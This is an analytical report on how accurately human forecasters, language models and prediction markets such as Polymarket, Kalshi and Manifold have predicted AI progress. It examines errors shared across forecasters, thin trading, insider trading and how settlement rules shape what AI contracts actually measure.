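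Some of the low figures may reflect the rules of the question more than doubts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay institute recognizes the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. Mayland concluded that an AI solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027, and so "pretty much ruled this out". His 2% may be scored as a good forecast even though AI solved a problem well before the end of 2027. The 5% forecast probably came from a question with looser rules, because under the Clay institute's rule a problem solved in 2026 could not have counted that year.

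### Forecasts by language models

LLMs have made far fewer scored forecasts about AI than people have. The largest test is CUSP, the set of questions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It covers 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. The researchers wrote questions about whether, how and when each advance would happen, and tested six models on advances that came after the models' training data ended.

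No model got more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, while answering "no" every time would have got 57%. The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were better at dating advances in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

CUSP tests only advances that have already happened, which makes the predicted dates look worse than they are. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, and every advance in the test had happened by March 2026, so the true dates for that model's questions fall within about seven months. Suppose a forecaster considers ten possible advances and correctly expects half in early 2026 and half in 2028, without knowing which are which. Only the early ones can be in the test, and any 2028 date the forecaster gave for one of them counts as two years late. CUSP is therefore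 only weak evidence that models underestimate the speed of AI.

One study asked people and GPT-4o the same questions about 100 advances in AI and gave them the same background documents. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5%. People were also better at predicting dates. But they may have had an advantage, because GPT-4o's training data end in 2023 and the participants answered after many of the advances had happened. Although the researchers told them to skip any advance they recognized, what they had heard may still have influenced some answers.

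CUSP also includes questions about events that had not yet happened. One asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would reach 83%, up from 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% the next month, earlier than any of the models had predicted. The researchers report no outcomes for the other forecasts of this kind, such as GPT-5.4's for Humanity's Last Exam, which runs to October 2027.

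Forecasting tournaments add little evidence because the ForecastBench and FutureEval results described earlier combine all subjects and don't show how well the systems predict AI milestones. The 5% forecast for a Millennium problem came partly from AI forecasting systems, which suggests that these systems made the same mistake as the human forecasters.

Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes AI as "a forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. About a year earlier, the institute had found that LLMs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party winning an election would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Many questions about AI milestones are also conditional, for instance on whether a laboratory releases its best model. The institute is now preparing a benchmark of conditional forecasts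 and testing models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay with a single change to see its effects.

### Why averaging did not help

Human forecasters, like LLMs, can share errors, and averaging then helps little. For forecasts of a number, the effect of averaging follows an exact rule:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Each person's error is the average forecast's error plus the difference between that person's forecast and the average. When we square this sum and average over everyone, the cross terms disappear because the differences from the average add up to zero. The variance is the average squared difference from the average forecast, so it measures how much people disagree.

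Suppose three people predict that AI will score 20%, 30% and 40% on FrontierMath, and it scores 94%. These forecasts are invented, but Todd's real forecast of 32% was above most of the panel's. The three forecasts are off by 74, 64 and 54 points, so their average squared error is 4,162.7. The average forecast, 30%, is off by 64 points, so its squared error is 4,096. The difference of 66.7 equals the variance of the forecasts, and it means averaging reduced the squared error by less than 2%.

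If the score had been 35% instead, the same three forecasts would have had an average squared error of 91.7, and averaging the forecasts would have reduced it to 25, a cut of almost three-quarters. Averaging removes 66.7 in both cases. The cases differ in the error the forecasts share, which averaging can't reduce.

Other ways of pooling forecasts don't remove a shared error either. Giving all the weight to the best of the three people would still produce only 40%. Extremizing, which helped the Good Judgment Project's polls, can make the error worse. Applied to the 5% chance of a Millennium solution in 2026 with the project's setting of 1.5, it would give 1.2% and lower the log score from −3.0 to −4.4. A market would avoid the error only if some well-funded traders don't share it.

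Forecasters on the LEAP panel disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between them accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Forecasters can disagree widely and still share a large error, so their disagreement doesn't show that their average is reliable.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Some forecasters seem to have extrapolated the trend incorrectly. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score has gone from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% after three more years, while doubling gives 32%. Scores can't keep doubling because they are capped at 100%, and some AI Digest respondents overestimated progress by expecting SWE-bench Verified to climb close to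 that cap.

Todd's other explanation is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. That was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and it might have worked if progress had slowed. Many other forecasters presumably did something similar, which would produce a shared error even if none of them were careless.

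Outdated information also harms forecasts more in a fast-moving field. OpenAI's August revenue is one example. Another is the AI Digest survey, which initially listed the best SWE-bench score as 55%, although o3 had already reached about 72%. The LEAP question on software tasks was also partly out of date before the survey closed.

Superforecasters may have a further problem, because the habits that earn high scores on ordinary questions favor predicting that little will change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes 50 years on average to happen. Until it does, anyone who says 0% has a better record than someone who says 2%. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, saying 2% every year earns a Brier score of 0.0196, only slightly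 better than the 0.0200 for saying 0%. A tournament that lasts a few years will therefore tend to reward people who underrate rare, large changes.

The choice of forecasters also matters, because two groups with good records on short-term questions disagreed about AI. According to the essay, Samotsvety was fairly optimistic that AI would bring rapid change, while the superforecasters chosen by the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament were more doubtful. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

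Some forecasters misjudged what benchmark scores meant for harder problems. Todd expected a larger gap than there turned out to be between solving difficult exercises with known answers and having a new mathematical idea. Mayland based part of his forecast on how long human mathematicians had failed to solve the Millennium problems, a natural starting point that may be a poor guide to how hard they are for a machine. He partly allowed for this, and his forecast for 2030 was 40%, compared with the panel's median of 20%.

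### How strong is the pattern?

Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think there is anything to explain, and some evidence supports them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged the predictions about right overall. Forecasts in the Metaculus tournament had no overall bias, and the AI Digest respondents did well on two benchmarks and overshot on a third. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people have predicted AI capabilities well simply by taking trend lines seriously, although the same people did worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents.

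Forecasts that are too low are also easier to spot. If someone predicts that AI will score 32% at the end of 2026 and it scores 94% in September, the forecast has already failed, whereas a forecast that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Anyone who reviews unfinished questions, as Todd did in October 2026, will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high, but we won't know until the year ends.

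How accurate forecasters seem also depends on which forecasts people review. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five that had settled by September 2026 came true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of that list would conclude that forecasters exaggerate.

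The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey are better evidence, because the organizers fixed the questions and deadlines in advance. In the 2022 tournament, both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI outcomes in the table. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was clearly too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and about right on the other two. So superforecasters and many experts do seem to underestimate AI progress, but this doesn't hold for everyone who forecasts AI.

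These questions are also far from independent. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the software tasks all rose with the same few generations of models, as did company revenue, so missing all four is closer to one error than to four. Likewise, the accurate groups may have made one correct judgment rather than several.

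## How much trading stands behind AI contracts, and what have they predicted?

Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold (which uses play money called mana) let traders bet on when a company will release a model, which company's model will top a leaderboard, whether any model will reach a given score, whether AI will solve a famous mathematical problem, whether a company will announce human-level AI, and what an AI company will be worth. Most of the money seems to go to leaderboard contracts that settle within a month. Contracts on AI milestones months or years away, which would be the most useful for judging an LLM's forecast, attract very little money.

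### Where the money goes

One busy AI question on Polymarket asks which company will have the best model at the end of the month. The answer comes from Arena, a site where people compare models' responses and vote for the better one. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists monthly trading volumes from August 2025 to October 2026, which total about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million for Kalshi's version. Polymarket's monthly volume fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's figures overstate the stakes because they count each contract as $1, whatever its price. Spending $10 on 1,000 contracts at one cent each adds $1,000 to the volume.

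Asterisk counted only $25 million in trading on which lab would have the top model, perhaps because it covered only contracts up to March 2026 that its author judged potentially useful. Either total is small compared with other trading on prediction markets. By Asterisk's count, sport makes up about 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sport, crypto prices and elections make up more than 80% on Polymarket. Trading on prediction markets reached $2 billion a week in 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). At that rate, October's best-model contracts made up roughly 0.05% of all trading.

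Some of the trading was also on outcomes that were hardly in doubt. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31?* shows that 531 people traded $447,000 on whether the French company Mistral would lead Arena at the end of 2025, when Google led. In April 2026, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* listed contracts on DeepSeek and Baidu leading at the end of that month. Both were priced at 0 cents, and each had more than $100,000 of trading. Some traders may have bought No at 99 cents or more for a small, nearly safe return, and others may have bought Yes for a slim chance at a large payout. Neither kind of trade adds much information about AI.

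Contracts with later deadlines draw much less trading. In June 2026, the contract on Anthropic having the best model at the end of that month had drawn $1.81 million, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year?* The equivalent contract for the end of the year had drawn $1,530. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* still displayed 67% for Anthropic and 15% for Google, just as it would if millions of dollars had been traded. When the whole year-end event had about $10,000 of trading, that total came from 89 traders making 1,427 transactions averaging about $7 each, according to Polymarket Explorer.

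Polymarket also lists five contracts on whether any model will reach a certain Arena score by the end of 2026. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* put total trading in all five at $95,000 in June, with only $38 in the previous 24 hours. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) showed $68,600 in trading on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for human-level AI) before 2027, with the contract trading at 14%.

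Contracts on release dates attract more trading, at least for a day or two. Miller reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (2026) that traders put $342,392 into contracts on the model in the 24 hours around its release. These contracts usually come in a series with different deadlines, which together give a rough distribution of dates. On 19 August 2026, Polymarket gave a 59% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 15 September and a 72% chance by the end of that month. These figures imply a 13% chance of a release in the second half of September and a 28% chance of a later release or none.

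For comparison, Asterisk found median trading of $82,000 on contracts that track risks such as wars and bank failures. It considered the $8,000 average on Kalshi's 2021 COVID contracts too low to be credible. In the last week of December, one of those contracts gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000. The Omicron variant arrived a week later, and cases passed that level. Each of the ten company contracts listed for the end of 2026 had less than a fifth of that average. Low trading matters more for distant deadlines, because Asterisk found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in contracts that lasted 90 days or more.

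### How to read a thin price

On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed an 18% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion when it first sold shares to the public. A Yes contract cost 21 cents and a No contract 85 cents. Offering No at 85 cents is equivalent to bidding 15 cents for Yes, so the displayed 18% was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell Yes, and nobody was offering to trade at that price.

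The same page listed this range at 21% in its frequently asked questions (FAQ), which used the cost of buying Yes. It listed the favorite, $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, at 65.5% at the top of the page, 68% in the FAQ and 62.8% in a written summary. An LLM forecast of 65% would be above or below the market price depending on which of these figures was used.

The page's eight outcomes covered every possibility, including no sale by the end of 2027, so exactly one would pay $1. Buying Yes on all eight would have cost $1.14, and selling Yes on all eight would have brought in 88 cents. Prices would have had to change a lot before either trade guaranteed a profit. The range in the example had $127,216 of trading, more than all five contracts on Arena scores had drawn by June.

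Accrue's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* lists the contract on a score of 1,650 by the end of 2026 with Yes at 11 cents and No at 90. If those are the prices at which one can buy, the bid for Yes is 10 cents and the ask is 11. That spread is much narrower than in the Anthropic example, but traders have put little money into the contract. The first trader on Accrue's list had bought 963 No contracts for about $800, and the next two had positions that cost about $2 and $11. A single program can create a one-cent spread by posting both the bid and the ask, and a trade of a few hundred dollars might use up either one. Before relying on a price, a reader should check how much is on offer at the bid and the ask, and when someone last traded.

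Sometimes one side of the order book is empty. A Kalshi contract for the end of 2026 asks which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that there were no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu in August. Without a bid, the order book sets no lower limit on the price.

Anthropic's contract in the same market traded near 60 cents when its model led OpenAI's best by about two points (85.99 to 83.94). But a panel that the article describes as eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. If the panel was right, a No contract on Anthropic that sold for about 40 cents was worth 65 cents, an expected profit of about 60% in four months. The price alone doesn't show whether traders had good reasons to doubt the panel or were too few to close the gap.

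### Why a distant price can stay wrong

Even a well-informed trader may not find it worthwhile to correct the price of a long-running contract, because the money is tied up until the contract settles. Suppose an AI milestone has a 5% chance of happening within three years and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar in the account grows to 1.04³ = $1.125 over those three years.

A Yes contract pays 5 cents on average. The savings account would grow the same money by 12.5%, so buying Yes beats it only at a price below 4.4 cents. A No contract pays 95 cents on average, so it beats the account only at a price below 84.5 cents, which means Yes must trade above 15.5 cents. Between 4.4 and 15.5 cents, nobody gains by correcting the price, even though the top of that range is about three times the true probability.

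In general, for an event with probability q, an interest rate r and a wait of T years, there is nothing to gain at any price p between these limits:

q / (1 + r)ᵀ < p < 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ

The range is always 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵀ wide, whatever the probability. It does the most damage to forecasts of unlikely events, because the same 11 cents is a small error for a 50% event and a very large one for a 5% event. These are the limits for a 5% event at 4% interest:

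| Time to settlement | Lowest price not worth correcting | Highest price not worth correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.9 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 3 years | 4.4 cents | 15.5 cents |
| 10 years | 3.4 cents | 35.8 cents |

Fees and the bid–ask spread widen the range further. With a year left on the OpenAI contract on AGI, for example, someone who buys No at 86 cents can expect to earn more than 4% interest, before fees, only if the chance of an announcement is below about 10.6%. A Yes price of 14 cents would therefore be weak evidence against a forecast of 11%.

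Traders can sell a contract before it resolves. If the Yes price falls from 15 cents to 5 in a month, someone who bought No at the start can sell and earn far more than they would in interest. But this depends on other traders moving the price, and they face the same calculation.

An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money in open positions. Kalshi began doing this in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar payment in 2025 for a short list of long-running contracts, mostly on elections and world politics. If the payment matches the interest available elsewhere, the range of prices at which trading isn't worthwhile closes. However, a professional who can earn 10% a year on other investments still gives up about 6% a year by holding a contract that pays 4%. If the contract had three years to run and the event had a 5% chance of happening, that trader would not trade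 at any price from about 4 to 20 cents.

### Prices before known outcomes

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. A week earlier, the Polymarket contract on a release by that date stood at 64%. It rose to 93% after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Miller's *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (2026). Polymarket traders also correctly expected Anthropic to reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026. The contract fell from 90% to 76% after the US government declared the company a supply-chain risk early that year, then recovered to 83%, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported. In May, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

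Prices on the best model of 2025 were less steady. When Kalshi opened its contract in November 2024, traders expected OpenAI to win. In March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI led OpenAI and Google for two weeks with 35%, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race*. By May, Google led Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* with 47%, and Google won.

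The year-end contract for 2026 may turn out similarly. In June, its prices implied a 67% chance for Anthropic and 15% for Google, but on 24 November three Google models topped Arena's text leaderboard, the best with a score of 1,539. In April, contract prices had implied a 54% chance that a model would reach 1,550 by the end of the year and a 26% chance that one would reach 1,600. None of these contracts had settled.

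The monthly leaderboard contracts look more accurate, but they are also easier to predict. The previous month's winner won again in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's list of Polymarket results. Always betting on the previous winner would have been right 86% of the time, and Anthropic's prices of 90% in April and 87% in June added little information beyond that rule. October 2026 was one of the two exceptions. With more than two weeks to go, traders already gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic, which had won the previous eight months, 23%, as 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

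The hardest test was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem before 2030. In July 2025, Manifold had three almost identical questions on this. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%, with 173 traders and 66,000 mana of trading. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* stood at 55% for 2025 to 2029, with 46 traders and 2,400 mana. The third question, with nearly the same title as the second, stood at 31% for those years and implied an average date of March 2034. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported.

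The question with the least trading came closest to the right answer, probably by luck. The price gap between the questions is more informative. Someone could have bought Yes on the first for 31 mana and No on the second for 45, paying 76 mana for a nearly certain payout of 100. Nobody had closed that gap, probably because the profit was only play money and might take years to arrive.

Narrower questions about the same problem were poor guides to the milestone. In December 2025, Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* gave a 22% chance that one team, which had been working publicly on the problem, would publish a solution. A different lab solved it first. Octagon reports that Kalshi's contract on the next award of a Millennium Prize opened at 20%, rose to 40% in early February 2026 and fell to 15%. Within months OpenAI had its solution. Daily Baltic's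 *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the prize was still unclaimed on 3 December and that OpenAI had said it wouldn't seek it. A low price on the award could therefore turn out to be right even though it didn't indicate that a solution was coming.

The table scores eight of these prices with the Brier formula. A coin toss would get 0.25 on each.

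| Event | Date of the price | Price | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI has the best model at the end of 2025 (Kalshi) | March 2025 | 35% | No | 0.12 |
| Google has the best model at the end of 2025 (Manifold) | May 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem before 2030 (Manifold) | July 2025 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
| Anthropic is worth $500 billion or more in 2026 (Polymarket) | Early 2026 | 83% | Yes | 0.03 |
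| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 by 23 April (Polymarket) | A week earlier | 64% | Yes | 0.13 |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of April (Polymarket) | April 2026 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June (Polymarket) | June 2026 | 87% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Google has the best model at the end of October (Polymarket) | 13 October 2026 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

The average squared error is 0.14. If every price had been exactly the right probability, the expected average would be 0.18. The prices did slightly better than that, but eight prices are far too few for the difference to mean anything. The Millennium problem accounts for about 40% of the total error, and replacing its 31% price with the 55% from its twin would lower the average to 0.11.

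The rows are not a random sample either, because they are prices that a journalist or a saved web page happened to record. Five of the eight concern the Arena leaderboard. Only the Millennium problem row concerns a capability years ahead, and its price was the least accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND, similarly lists the lack of resolved forecasts of human-level AI as a reason that the field can't yet check its calibration.

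### Insiders

People who work at AI companies often know the answers to these questions before anyone else. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The trades looked suspicious, but the report didn't establish who owned the accounts. More companies were extending their rules against trading on confidential information to cover prediction markets. Asterisk reported that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, and Fortune reported that by August Kalshi was cracking down on insider trading.

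Release dates give insiders the most obvious opportunity to trade on private information, because a company chooses its own date. Insiders could also know about a capability result before it is announced. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, so its staff could have known the outcome before the announcement.

An insider's bet, like any informed trade, makes the price more accurate if the bet is large enough to move it. Asterisk objects that such a market only makes private information public, often days before the company would have announced it. The rise in the GPT-5.5 contract's price after the Codex leak shows the same effect without an illicit trade. It revealed much about OpenAI's schedule but almost nothing about how quickly models were improving.

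Insiders also cause makers, the people who post offers, to lose money. Suppose a maker thinks a release has a 20% chance and offers Yes at 22 cents, hoping to earn two cents a contract. If 10% of the buyers are insiders who buy only when the release is certain, the contracts the maker sells pay out with probability 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, so the maker loses an average of six cents on each. One insider among every 40 buyers would wipe out the two-cent profit. The maker can respond by raising the ask above 28 cents, offering fewer contracts or leaving the market. The spread then widens, and ordinary traders with useful but incomplete information find it harder to trade.

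Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the deadline is. In the last few days before a release, an insider's trades may make the price much more accurate. Months ahead, even the company may not know the release date, so insiders have less to reveal, but market makers who have lost money to insiders before may still stay away.

### Attempts to move prices

Someone might also trade to change the price. Journalists increasingly quote Polymarket, and an AI company, its investors or its critics could benefit from a chart that makes a milestone look close or far off. Well-documented cases involving AI contracts are hard to find, but many of the contracts would be cheap to move. By June, the contract on Anthropic leading at the end of 2026 had drawn $1,530 of trading in total, so a few hundred dollars might have moved the displayed 67% a lot.

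*Crowds Believe in You* relies on better-informed traders to correct such prices. This works for a contract that settles soon. If a manipulator raises the price of an event with a 20% chance to 40 cents, others can buy No at 60 cents when it is worth 80. It works much less well for a distant milestone. If a manipulator raises the price of an event with a 5% chance to 15 cents, and the contract settles in three years, others can buy No at 85 cents for an average payout of 95 cents, a gain of 11.8%. A savings account at 4% would pay 12.5% over the same period, so traders who only want the best return have no reason to correct the price.

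With leaderboard contracts, a trader could also try to influence the result. Arena ranks models by users' votes, so a trader with a large position has a reason to vote for one company's model whenever its answers are recognizable. When two models are a few points apart at the end of the month, a few such votes might change the outcome. Asterisk's objection to Arena is instead that AI experts don't consider a ranking based on votes, without objective task scores, a credible measure of which model is best.

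## How do settlement rules change what an AI contract predicts?

Arena's votes determine which contracts pay, whether or not the votes identify the best model. The price of "Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of 2026" is therefore a forecast of what one table on Arena's website will show at noon New York time on 31 December. Someone who thinks Anthropic builds the most capable models but voters will prefer Google's answers should buy No.

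Every contract has a settlement rule that specifies the source, the date and how ties are broken. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite results for the same AI model or mathematical proof, so a price is hard to interpret without the rule's text.

### Polymarket's "best AI model" contracts

Arena turns its users' votes on pairs of unnamed models into scores. If one model leads another by d points, it should win this share of their contests:

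share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

These scores measure models only against each other. On 24 November the top model had 1,539 points, 11 short of the 1,550 that one of Polymarket's score contracts requires. A model with 1,550 points would win about 51.6% of votes against that model, a difference few users would notice.

Arena voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists, so Arena publishes its table in two forms. One uses "style control", which adjusts the scores for length and formatting, and the other doesn't. Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 uses the table without style control. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June*, which attracted 1,747 traders and about $1 million, has a nearly identical rule but uses the table with style control. Apart from the dates and a note in parentheses, the titles differ only in that the first has "best" where the second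 has "top". If one company's model wins votes mainly through its formatting, the two rules could produce different winners even on the same day.

Polymarket has also changed how it picks the winner from the table. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October* reproduces the rule for October 2025, under which the highest Arena score wins and alphabetical order of company names breaks a tie. Under the rule for the end of 2026, the model's rank decides the winner, with ties broken first by score, including any unrounded value behind the displayed one, and then by alphabetical order.

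The switch from score to rank probably makes little difference. Arena has let models share a rank when the margins of error around their scores overlap, but the model with the highest score always ranks first, alone or tied. Score then breaks any tie for first, so that model wins under either rule.

Counting unrounded scores could change which company wins. Suppose OpenAI's best model has 1,540.4 points and Google's has 1,539.6, so both appear as 1,540 on the page. Anyone applying the 2025 rule to the displayed scores would call this a tie and settle the contract for Google, because G comes before O. Under the 2026 rule, OpenAI wins. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* contract, which uses the same leaderboard, breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then in favor of the model released earlier. The last two steps favor older models, which have had more time to collect votes.

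The contract depends on a single reading of the table, so a company could lead Arena all year and still lose if another company overtakes it on the last morning. A model released on 30 December would count only if Arena had tested and listed it by noon the next day. If the site is down at noon, Polymarket waits and uses the first reading after it returns. If Arena closes for good, Polymarket will use another, unspecified source. By contrast, Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach 1600 coding arena score* settles as "No" if the leaderboard disappears permanently, so its price includes the small chance that the website shuts down.

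Contracts on the "best" model for coding have changed even more. Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* covers a Polymarket contract for the end of 2025 that used LiveBench, where a program marks the answers. Polymarket's *Will Google have the best coding AI model*, for July 2026, instead uses people's votes on coding questions at Arena. A chart combining the two years' prices would therefore join forecasts of two different things.

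### Two contracts under one title

Websites that compare prices across exchanges can hide differences in settlement rules. In March 2026, Prediction Hunt's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Kalshi and Polymarket prices for the end of the year side by side. Kalshi's contract depended on the LiveBench coding score. Polymarket's depended on which company would first reach 1,550 points on Arena's general text leaderboard, which isn't specific to coding, and it was possible that no company would reach that score.

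Prediction Hunt described the difference in prices as an "active arbitrage window", meaning a chance to make a riskless profit, but a trader could have lost the whole stake. OpenAI's Yes contract cost 12 cents on Polymarket, and its No contract cost 69 cents on Kalshi. Buying both for 81 cents would have guaranteed a dollar if they had been about the same event. But both contracts pay nothing if OpenAI leads LiveBench on 31 December and no model has reached 1,550 on Arena. The site also averaged prices from the two exchanges to put Anthropic at 37.8%, which isn't the probability of any event.

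Dune (2026), a data company, notes that Kalshi's contracts on when OpenAI and Anthropic will go public settle on the announcement, while Polymarket's settle on the first day of trading. These are usually one or two business days apart. The gap rarely matters for a forecast made a year in advance, but it could decide a contract whose deadline falls between the two events.

### Kalshi's coding contract

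Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, the official terms of the LiveBench contract, bases settlement on the "Coding Average" column at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December. If several companies tie for first place, their Yes contracts split the dollar, rounded down to the cent. In a three-way tie, a Yes contract on any of the three companies would pay 33 cents and a No contract 67 cents.

The Coding Average combines two kinds of task, writing code and completing code that someone else began, according to 商傳媒. Its leader isn't always the model that programmers prefer. In June 2026, FutureSearch's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* reported that OpenAI held the top two places on LiveBench, with 83.62 and 82.47 points, while Anthropic's best listed model had 82.09. Developers generally preferred Claude, whose models also led SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. FutureSearch gave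 Anthropic a 44% chance of winning the contract and OpenAI 39%. A forecaster who considered only developers' opinions would presumably have favored Anthropic by more.

Kalshi lists nine companies, and all nine Yes contracts pay nothing if a tenth company leads. This could happen, since a model from Abacus.AI, which has no contract, was fifth on the Coding Average in August with 82.47 points. The panel of eight that 商傳媒 reported on gave unlisted companies a 9.5% chance of leading. If that is right, the nine Yes contracts together are worth 90.5 cents instead of a dollar. Rescaling the prices to add up to 100%, as people often do, would wrongly raise a 35% chance for Anthropic to almost 39%. Polymarket's October 2025 contract on the best model avoided this problem by including an "Other" outcome.

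The panel gave Anthropic 35%, while the market price was nearly 60 cents. This gap is weak evidence that human experts disagreed with the market, because 商傳媒 calls the group an "AI panel" of experts, which could mean people or language models. But the panel's reasoning was specific to LiveBench. Seven of the eight thought a version of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's Codex line, which specializes in programming, was most likely to change the market. FutureSearch had also argued that the Codex models suit LiveBench's mix of tasks. Traders may have given more weight to Anthropic's two-point lead. The contract settles on 31 December, but one result won't show which estimate was better.

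LiveBench could also change before the deadline. Kalshi ignores score revisions made after the deadline, but its terms don't cover an earlier redesign. LiveBench has rewritten its questions and reorganized its coding tests in the past, for instance by moving "agentic" coding, where a model works through a task in many steps, into a separate category. FutureSearch warned that another reorganization like this could shift the advantage between Anthropic and OpenAI.

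The contract also covers a company's product, including any safety filters. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July with a new filter that sometimes blocks harmless coding requests. According to 商傳媒, some experts think the model's leading score of 85.99 already reflects this filter. A stricter filter could make the contract settle against Anthropic even if the underlying model didn't get worse.

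### When the test changes

A contract on a benchmark score avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on who is ahead, but it does depend on how testers run the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, the test's maker. The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup, the software through which a model receives the test and responds to it, and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

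A contract on whether any model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would therefore have paid out on this result if its rule accepted the adapted setup, but not if it required the standard one. Someone who had forecast 80% would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the contract paid out and 0.64 if it did not. The choice of setup also affects which company is ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which is higher than Astra's score on that setup.

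A benchmark can also become less useful while forecasts about it are still open. The AI Digest respondents overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that perhaps 5–10% of the benchmark's 500 questions are faulty, and found that the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the questions. A forecast that the top score would reach 90% would therefore have been partly a forecast of how models would do on faulty questions.

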